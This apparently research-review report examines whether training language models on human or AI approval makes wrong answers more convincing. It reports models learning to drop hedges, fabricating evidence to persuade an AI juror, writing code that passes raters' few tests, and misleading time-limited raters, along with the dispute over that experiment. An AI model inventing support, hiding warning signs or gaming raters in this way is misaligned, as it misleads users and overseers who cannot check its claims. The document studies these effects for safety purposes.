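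However, better discrimination did not lead to better answers. Participants answered the exam-style questions themselves and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. A warning is most useful to someone who has a better option, such as looking the answer up.

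The student-dropout experiment gives a starker example of explanations that persuade people without helping them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Some participants read a text describing which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's suggestion. Of these participants, those with no previous experience of AI switched to right suggestions 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time. Those with experience did so 51.1% and 36.9% of the time. Spillner and colleagues compared these groups after the fact and did not test the differences between right and wrong suggestions within each group, so the figures are rough.

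Many participants hardly read the explanations, spending less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45% of cases. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those tested missed it. The AI had agreed with their first answer in that case, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. An explanation can evidently influence people who notice little more than that it is there and roughly what it looks like.

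### Explanations of wrong answers

Some researchers have studied errors more directly by having a model defend a false claim. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also read a short explanation by GPT-3.

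A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better protected. People who said they knew more about the topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

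Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that falsehoods are easier to argue for. The researchers had also selected the explanations for quality, so the results show the effect of good deceptive explanations rather than of a model's ordinary mistakes. The trivia half of the experiment contains at least one error, because it counts as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black, when flight recorders are bright orange.

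Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations of false headlines were about 0.35 points less effective when the conclusion did not follow from the facts given. Some readers evidently notice when an argument is invalid.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports the same pattern in live conversation. During an online quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, tried to talk people into a given answer. It was more persuasive than humans with a financial incentive to persuade, whether the answer was right or wrong. Quiz takers' accuracy rose when it argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. An analysis of the texts suggests that the model may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction.

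An AI adviser's history of wrong answers protects users only if they find out that the answers were wrong. In experiments described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants spent up to five minutes discussing each of a series of questions with an AI adviser. When participants did not learn the correct answers afterwards, advisers that had previously argued for wrong answers were just as persuasive as those that had argued for right ones.

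### An early fact-checking experiment

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports both the benefit and the harm of explanations in a small study with the first generation of ChatGPT. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims that other people had deliberately made hard to check were true. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict 78% of the time. People who read them judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who had no help. People who read Wikipedia passages instead judged 73% correctly, but took 2.53 minutes per claim, compared with 1.01 minutes for those who read an explanation.

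Readers did much better with right explanations than with wrong ones, a difference the averages don't show. They judged 87% of claims correctly when the explanation was right but only 35% when it was wrong, which was worse than people with no help (49%) and people who read the passages (54%). Many said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

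Si and colleagues also showed people two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, showing both sides lowered overall accuracy. On these figures, showing both sides is better only if stopping someone from accepting a wrong answer matters at least about 2.4 times as much as getting someone to accept a right one.

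The break-even ratio for ordinary explanations depends on what people would otherwise have done. The table gives the ratio for several comparisons. For people who saw no AI verdict, "accepted" means they reached the same verdict as the AI.

| Comparison | AI's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Break-even stakes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: explanation instead of no help | 78% | 61% → 87% | 51% → 65% | 6.6 |
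| Si and colleagues: explanation instead of Wikipedia passages | 78% | 79% → 87% | 46% → 65% | 1.5 |
| Mishra and colleagues: explanation added to advice | 75% | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 6 |
| Mishra and colleagues: separate verdicts added to advice | 75% | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | 2.4 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, the explanations helped in every row. But they did only slightly better than the source passages, and the figures from Si and colleagues are approximate because each group had just 16 people. The explanations' clearest advantage over the passages was speed.

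### When explanations help readers catch mistakes

In one experiment, explanations helped students both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers had picked the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations agreed with it 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only the answers. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Students who saw explanations had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, above the AI's 60%.

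This result is the most favorable to the view that rewarding convincing explanations is harmless. Explanations both reduced underreliance and helped students catch errors, but the students still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people, all with backgrounds in science or engineering.

The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as text or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who read explanations corrected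 only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations may help more with logic questions because the question and the explanation are both verbal arguments. A reader can compare the two line by line, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. If so, the explanations helped because readers could check them. But the tasks also used different models, so the experiments cannot isolate the cause.

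Access to evidence may matter in a similar way. In a fact-checking study that kept two source documents within easy reach, Warren and colleagues found that people used correct AI verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time. These people distinguished right from wrong advice far better than the car buyers did, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Adding explanations did not detectably change how often people used the verdicts.

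Explanations reduced how much people checked. Among participants without a written explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Some participants said reading the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, so explanations may have replaced some checking and guided the rest.

The larger dataset analysed by Berger and colleagues gives no reason to expect explanations to help in general. It covers more than 50,000 decisions made with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or related aids. Across these versions, neither people's discrimination nor their willingness to accept advice showed a clear pattern. Expert dermatologists, for example, did no better with explained advice than with advice alone.

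### Prompted explanations and trained ones

All of these researchers varied what readers saw by asking a model for a different style, adding or removing an explanation, or telling the model which side to argue for. None of them trained a model on readers' approval, so their experiments can show how people respond to a given explanation, but not what kind of explanation such training would produce or whether it would make the model's answers more or less accurate.

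Marusich and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o for extremely persuasive text worked no better than asking for mildly persuasive text, but training on raters' judgments might have a different effect. The extreme request produced exaggeration, which raters would probably mark down. Training would then steer the model towards wording they approved of, and so might find more effective ways to persuade than a one-line instruction does. It might also make explanations more useful, if raters can check them and reward the sound ones.

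The AIs in these experiments were also wrong far more often than the "usually right" models this report considers. Most were right between 50% and 78% of the time, in some cases because the researchers included extra errors so that there would be enough to study. People who rarely see mistakes may read explanations differently, and probably less carefully.

In the study by Si and colleagues, when people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (about 41% of cases). One explanation called false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers and raters can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. Training on raters' approval would discourage such contradictions, but the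 model could avoid them either by correcting the verdict or by leaving out the facts that revealed the mistake.

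## What training selects when it rewards convincingness

Training on approval changes which explanations readers see, partly by selecting among a model's drafts for the same prompt. Its effect on wrong answers depends on how those drafts differ.

### Choosing among four drafts

Suppose a model knows the answer to 90% of questions and is mistaken about the other 10%. It gives the same answer to a question in every draft, and only the explanation varies. Warning signs, such as a hedge or a gap, appear in 20% of drafts with a right answer and 70% of drafts with a wrong one. The rater cannot check the answers and prefers drafts without warning signs. After training, the model behaves as if it wrote four drafts for each question and kept one without warning signs if any of them had none.

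A sign now reaches the user only if all four drafts contain one. The chance that the user sees one falls from 70% to about 24% (0.7⁴) for wrong answers, and from 20% to about 0.2% (0.2⁴) for right answers. The model makes the same number of mistakes as before. The last column of the table is for a variant in which errors are random.

| Per 10,000 answers | Before training | After, if errors are systematic | After, if errors are random |
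|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no sign | 7,200 | 8,986 | 9,563 |
| Right, with a sign | 1,800 | 14 | 28 |
| Wrong, with a sign | 700 | 240 | 11 |
| Wrong, no sign | 300 | 760 | 398 |

Signs are rarer after training, but they are stronger evidence that an answer is wrong. Answers with a sign were wrong 28% of the time before training and are wrong 94% of the time after it. Answers without a sign are less trustworthy than before, because about 8% of them are now wrong, up from 4%.

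If users accept every answer without a sign and reject every answer with one, training leads them to accept 1,786 more right answers and 460 more wrong ones. This change is a net benefit only if the harm of accepting a wrong answer is less than about 3.9 times the benefit of accepting a right one. Stronger selection lowers this limit. With eight drafts to choose from, only 6% of wrong answers would keep a sign, and with no signs left the limit would be about 2.6.

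The measure d′ would not reveal the damage. It rises from about 1.4 to 2.2 because the few remaining signs are so informative. This rise is misleading because d′ is based on the assumption that impressions of soundness follow bell curves, whereas here an answer either has a sign or doesn't. Before training, a cautious user could accept 80% of right answers while accepting only 30% of wrong ones. To keep to 30% after training, the user would have to reject many answers that look good, and would accept only 39% of the right ones.

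### Random and systematic errors

The result is very different if drafts answering the same question vary independently. Suppose each draft has a 90% chance of being right on every question, and the signs are as common as before. Of the drafts without a sign, 96% are right, because wrong drafts carry signs more often. A rater with the same preference and knowledge as before now raises the model's accuracy from 90% to about 96%. Users accept 2,363 more right answers and 98 more wrong ones, so the break-even ratio is 24.

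Selecting for convincingness filters out random errors but makes systematic ones more convincing. In the earlier example about the appeal deadline, if three drafts give the correct 14 days and a fourth gives 30 days with a hedge, a preference for unhedged text favours the right number. If all four drafts give 30 days, the rater can only choose among different wordings of the same mistake.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm, standardises rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt, so a response gains only by scoring above the group's average. Suppose four drafts give the same wrong number and only one is free of hedges. If that draft gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the standardised scores are about +1.7 and −0.6. The drafts differ only in their wording, so the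 model can learn only about wording from these scores. If all four drafts are free of hedges, every score is zero and the model gets no signal to correct the number.

This simplification favours the opposing argument. Models apply what they learn on one question to others, and the easiest way to write an explanation without gaps may be to find the right answer. A model that can search the web might learn from other questions to look up the rule, and so correct an error that used to appear in every draft.

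How far selection helps therefore depends on which kind of error is more common, and two studies suggest that systematic errors make up a growing share. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared a model's default answer with 15 further samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got bigger, while self-consistent errors stayed level or became slightly more common.

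Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found something similar when a model reasons before it answers. The Qwen3 models can reason first or answer directly with the same weights, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning. With reasoning on, the models made far fewer errors. The share of problems on which they got fewer than half of their eight attempts right fell from about 37% to 14%. But their wrong answers matched each other more often. On competition mathematics, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30% to 49%. It rose in all ten comparisons, and the effect remained when the analysis included only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

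These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and even 49% agreement leaves a good deal of variety to select from. Still, both results suggest that the errors that survive improvement tend to be the ones every draft shares. These errors are also harder for a user to find by asking again. A method that looks for disagreement between samples scored 0.88 at detecting one model's inconsistent errors on science questions, but 0.46 at detecting its self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. Asking a second model may help more. Tan and colleagues report that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong.

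### Do raters and judges mark down hedges?

The four-draft example assumes that the rater prefers text without warning signs. Hedges are the easiest sign to study, and the early evidence supports the assumption. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and openings such as "I think it's" −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, raters chose hedged text about 9% less often than plain text. They also slightly preferred plain text to emphatically certain text.

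Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after training on human preferences. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the earlier versions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the trained versions did the reverse. The hedges would have been worth keeping because hedged answers were less likely to be right. When the researchers asked nine models from 2023 to state how sure they were, 32% of answers with a hedge were right, compared with 53% of answers with an expression of certainty.

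Readers also responded to hedges. In a game about obscure capitals, 25 people relied on answers with hedged openings about 10% of the time and on those with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, almost as if the plain ones had declared certainty. Removing a hedge therefore makes readers more likely to rely on an answer, even if no confident phrase replaces it. Using these rates in the four-draft example shrinks the changes in acceptance of right and wrong answers by a fifth each, so the break-even ratio stays at 3.9.

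Overconfidence also had a lasting effect in the game. In another version, with feedback after each answer, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 86% in later rounds, when the AI's wording was again a reliable guide. Players who had instead seen five right answers with needless hedges averaged 98%.

Later work on reward models finds a stronger bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every AI judge tested, including GPT-4o, penalised answers that stated a level of confidence, especially those that expressed doubt. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers. Hedging the correct answer this way reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On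 school mathematics, the model that led a standard leaderboard at the time scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one about 74% of the time.

The same five models usually preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer with a hedge. On school mathematics, four of them did so at least 94% of the time and the fifth, an older model, 73% of the time. The one exception was a model that chose the hedged version 63% of the time on one set of questions. Even a near-unanimous preference is weak evidence of how large the penalty for hedging is. A reward model gives each text a fixed score, so even a tiny penalty makes the hedged version lose every comparison between otherwise identical answers. The drop of 22.6 points is better evidence, because there the penalty had to outweigh the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one.

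People's preferences are less uniform. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find features that distinguish pairs of responses in seven collections of preference data, then checked which features predicted the raters' choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower than those that answered directly. In the Reddit data, definitive answers had a win rate 8 points higher. In PRISM, however, responses that gave definitive opinions had a win rate 8 points lower than more neutral ones, and in Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's circumstances had no significant effect.

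Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so their results concern advice and opinion. A rater who wants a balanced answer about abortion may still want a direct one about a filing deadline. The category of uncertain or deflecting responses also combines useful hedges with evasions, which raters had good reason to dislike.

Training could greatly amplify even a moderate preference against hedging. A 14-point difference means hedged responses win about 43 of 100 comparisons. With the penalty strength used earlier (τ = 0.1), training to the optimum would make the odds of a hedged response about 17 times lower. Real training stops short of the optimum, and raters in other collections may favor hedged responses.

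The bias also seems easier to remove than the opposing argument implies. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged from plain text, and subtracted it. The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell to about zero, and accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, the reward models still scored plain wording higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and usually scored hedged wording higher when they had not. Such a reward would favour informative hedges. The researchers did not train a language model with the corrected reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model's hedges would survive.

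Reassuring details can be as much of a problem as missing hedges. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. One response exceeded the limit, and the other had a heading that labeled its texts as under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as the judge, correctly chose the second response, but it gave credit for the heading without counting the characters. It named none of the four reasons a human expert gave. The larger o3 counted the characters and named three of the reasons. A model could win credit from a judge like o3-mini by adding the heading to texts of any length.

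The judges o3 and o3-mini picked the right response about equally often, so measuring accuracy does not expose this weakness. Training on verdicts alone made it worse by moving the judges' reasons further from those of human experts. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded a judge for its reasons, it found 37% of the experts' reasons, compared with 25% under training on verdicts alone.

### Training a model to shift beliefs

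Selection can only choose among the texts that a model already writes. Over many rounds of training, tactics that were rare at first can become common, and explanations can acquire false support as well as lose warning signs. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, showed this with cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the prosecutor. It received a fixed list of evidence and had three messages in which to persuade a second model, playing the juror, that the defendant was guilty. After each message the juror stated a probability of guilt. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

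final probability of guilt − initial probability of guilt

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. Neutral jurors started at a probability of 50%, while stubborn jurors started at 10% and demanded overwhelming evidence.

Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Against stubborn jurors, the average shift in belief rose from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. The number of invented facts per game also rose more than fourfold, from about one to over six against a stubborn juror. The smaller model invented evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one. This happened even though the instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

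In one case about the theft of a sailor's bag, the trained model cited a handwritten confession that was not on the list of evidence, and then surveillance video from a public house. No court before 1913 had such video, and a human juror would probably have found the claim absurd. The AI juror was instructed that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had little reason to object. In this experiment, training favored arguments that exploited a particular reader's weakness. This doesn't show that a model trained this way would fool people, though people who can't check its claims have weaknesses too.

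The habit carried over to tasks outside the models' training. The prosecutors also invented more claims when they played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist advising a patient. The larger model's invented claims more than doubled.

Honest argument earned rewards as well. Wei and colleagues classified the tactics in 8,800 games against stubborn jurors into 31 legitimate and 11 illegitimate kinds, and allowed for differences between cases and prompts. Misrepresenting the evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief. Appeals to logic were also associated with larger shifts. These correlations cannot establish which tactics changed the jurors' minds, but they suggest that the reward did not favor lying in itself. Training rewarded any tactic that persuaded the juror, and false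 evidence was easy to produce.

The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions. The researchers collected invented claims from models at different stages of training, showed each model the real evidence, and asked whether the claims were true. Models with more training accepted more of the same claims as true. They made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial than when it came on its own. Yet the claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which fits with the video recording. Some of the inventions therefore seem to be errors the model does not detect, rather than deliberate lies. This could make warning signs harder to restore, because a model can selectively hedge its false claims only if it can tell which ones are false.

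The experiment differs from ordinary approval training in several ways, so the fourfold increase is a poor guide to how much false support such training would add. The prosecutor had to argue for guilt whatever the truth, so its reward did not depend on being right. A chatbot can choose its answer, and raters will favour the right one at least when they can recognise it. The models were small, although a 14-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern. The juror was another AI whose belief was itself the reward, whereas raters usually compare two responses and may punish a claim that looks suspicious. Still, rewarding belief alone led the prosecutor to invent evidence, which nobody had intended, despite an instruction to be honest.

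Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent the misconduct. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped a little at first, but the effect faded during training, and in some games the model used a tactic just after writing in its reasoning that the tactic was forbidden. Teaching the models to detect invented claims made them almost perfect at detection but barely changed their conduct.

Penalties worked better. An AI auditor looked for the 11 illegitimate tactics, and the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found, enough to cancel the reward for raising the juror's belief by 30 percentage points. The penalty cut the number of such tactics per game by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Coercive tactics fell more than false or distorted claims did.

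The penalties limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Their average shift in belief grew by 27% and 26%, compared with roughly 75% and 130% without penalties, though from slightly different starting points. Showing the models honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini before the penalised training improved both results, with misconduct falling by 72% and 61% and the shift in belief growing by 31% and 49%.

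The auditor could penalise invented evidence because it could compare the prosecutor's claims with the full list of real evidence. In a check on 30 games, human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts. A rater who has only the model's answer and explanation can penalise a false claim only if it looks false.

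## Human raters who cannot check: a disputed experiment

The best-known experiment on approval training with human raters is by Wen and colleagues, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They trained language models on rewards designed to imitate people's judgements, then paid people to judge the models' answers under time limits. Raters approved the models' answers more often after the models were trained, although the answers were no better. Three other researchers later reviewed the code and concluded that flaws in the set-up may explain much of this result.

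### Tasks, rewards and raters

The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. One came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

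The researchers wanted the training reward to reflect people's verdicts rather than correctness. For the reading task, they trained a task-specific reward model on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, and a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies.

The researchers had too little data to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This crude rule correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

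The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 computer science and engineering students. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All the raters earned more for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
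|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, of all verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed, and it fell by 1.8 points under the general reward. After training on the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. The acceptance rates for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a different mix of questions.

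The figures for the general reward also reveal what happened to right answers. Approving a right answer makes raters' verdicts more accurate, and approving a wrong one makes them less accurate. The changes in approval (+9.4), mistaken verdicts (+7.4) and correctness (−1.8) therefore determine where the extra approval went:

right answers approved: (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) / 2 = +0.1 points

wrong answers approved: (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = +9.3 points

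Both are shares of all answers. Raters gave nearly all of the extra approval to wrong answers, so if users behaved like these raters, the training would do harm at almost any stakes ratio. The results in the other two columns look no better. Assuming correctness stayed the same, the share of right answers that raters approved fell by about 5 points under the task-specific reward and did not change in programming.

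Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. On reading questions, raters used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training. Over 70% of the readers made more mistakes after the model was trained, under either reward, as did 90% of the programmers. With only ten programmers, though, that last result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

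### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Many of the changes fit the argument that training removes warning signs. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent. It invented evidence both before and after training, but some of what it invented before training was nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access publishing, which makes research free to read, the trained model supported the wrong option with statistics about the British and Australian economies that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated. The rater gave these statistics as a reason for agreeing.

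Training changed the model's programs in a similar way. A wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote before training, but afterward wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

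The researchers also trained models on correctness alone. These models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often than those of models trained on approval. On the reading task, however, their explanations were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure, so approval rose little even though the answers improved. This supports one argument that rewarding convincing explanations is harmless: people may reject right answers if a model isn't rewarded for explaining them well.

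The researchers also failed to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance. An earlier version of the method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared.

### The re-examination

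In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often or how strongly that happens in ordinary training. They had planned to build on the work, and began by rerunning the code for the reading task with the general reward.

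In the rerun, as in the original, reward rose while correctness fell slightly. But each trained model gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. The researchers traced the problem to the information available during training.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's answer and argument, but not the story, so it could not check claims or quotations against the text. It could favour arguments that sounded right but had little basis for telling whether they were correct.

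The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, so the model in training received too little of the story. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86 to 88% of cases. The model in training usually had to guess, and since nearly all its guesses were the same letter, training could do little except improve its arguments for that letter. Its errors were systematic, the kind that selection makes more convincing, but the shortened text had caused many of them.

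Programming had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off the task description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code that is harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on programming.

They then repeated the reading experiment with several changes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. The model now reasoned before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and arguing afterwards. They also instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story word for word. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

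To find out how much the full story mattered, the researchers removed it and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model learned little that was useful. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must have helped prevent it, but the researchers did not test them separately.

### The original authors' reply

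The original authors regard the limited information as part of the design. Real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long text, and a reward model without the text is in a similar position. The authors add that training software commonly shortens inputs. They also say that any deception of the human raters was unintended, in the sense that they never instructed a model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

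The reply is reasonable about the reward model. Raters often judge claims about sources they have not read, and a reward model trained on their judgments will lack the same information. But the reward model in the experiment was less able to check claims than the raters it was meant to imitate. The experiment's human raters could at least look up a few points in the passage. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had not read the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that they had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

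The reply is weaker on the shortened stories given to the model in training. A rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the text from the model, and a developer who noticed the problem would fix it. Models do sometimes have to answer without the information they need, for example when a search fails, and the experiment may represent those cases fairly. A good model would then admit that it does not know, but the reading task required the model to choose an answer.

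Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these limits, which is not quite right. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the main text does not discuss the omission and describes the training as standard practice.

### When training improves the answers

The dispute suggests that the effect of approval training depends on whether the model can find the right answer and whether the reward favours right answers over ones that only look right.

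| Training run | Could the model find the right answer? | Could the reward recognise it? | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading task, general reward | Rarely | No | Fell by 1.8 points |
| Repeated reading task, full story | Yes | Often | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Repeated reading task, shortened story | Rarely | No | Stayed near chance |
| Original programming task | Sometimes | Only through two easy tests | Hardly changed |

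The programming task is now the stronger part of the original evidence. Most problem descriptions were complete, and a correct program would have earned the full reward. But any program that passed the two easy tests would have earned it too, and training did little to make programs correct. The model's ability still mattered, since a small model may find it much easier to pass two tests than to solve a hard problem. Such a reward is also plausible, because raters did check programs with a few simple tests.

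The re-examination leaves the main question about convincing explanations open. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. They defined reward hacking as a rising reward with falling correctness, but a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to notice. After their improved training, 28% of answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how many of these would have fooled a rater.

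Greater accuracy could nonetheless outweigh the damage. Suppose the improved training had raised acceptance of wrong answers as much as the original did, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Since wrong answers became much rarer, raters would have accepted about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers, down from about 24. Users would accept fewer errors overall, even though they would be less likely to catch each one that remained.

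The original experiment also provides little direct evidence about models that are usually right. On the reading task, the model chose between two options and was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. This is close to chance, so its arguments were a poor guide to the answer. A model that is right 95% of the time makes different mistakes, and people read its explanations with different expectations. The experiment shows that people can accept many more wrong answers after this kind of training, but the size of the increase may be different for better models.

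### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the problem can arise even with unlimited data and perfectly consistent raters. In its model, the rater sees only part of what happens in the AI's environment, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the AI on that basis. Training then favours whatever the rater believes to be good.

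Let J be the average true value of what the AI does, and let J_obs be its average value as it appears to the rater. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the AI, counting cases without overestimation as zero, and let E⁻ be the same for underestimation. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rater either approves or rejects each answer, then E⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and E⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. Under the general reward on the reading task, the gap between approval and correctness grew by 11.2 points. A rise in approved wrong answers accounts for 9.3 of these points. The other 1.9 came from a fall in rejected right answers, mostly because there were fewer right answers to reject.

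Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to some other way the AI could behave:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the AI looks better to the rater and the rater overestimates it more (J_obs and E⁺ both rise).
- **Overjustification** means that the rater underestimates the AI less, but the AI achieves less of real value (E⁻ and J both fall).

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets with a supervisor for an hour a week. Explaining last week's work takes 15 minutes, which leaves time to plan the next steps. If the student spends the whole hour explaining, the supervisor understands the work more fully, but the project suffers.

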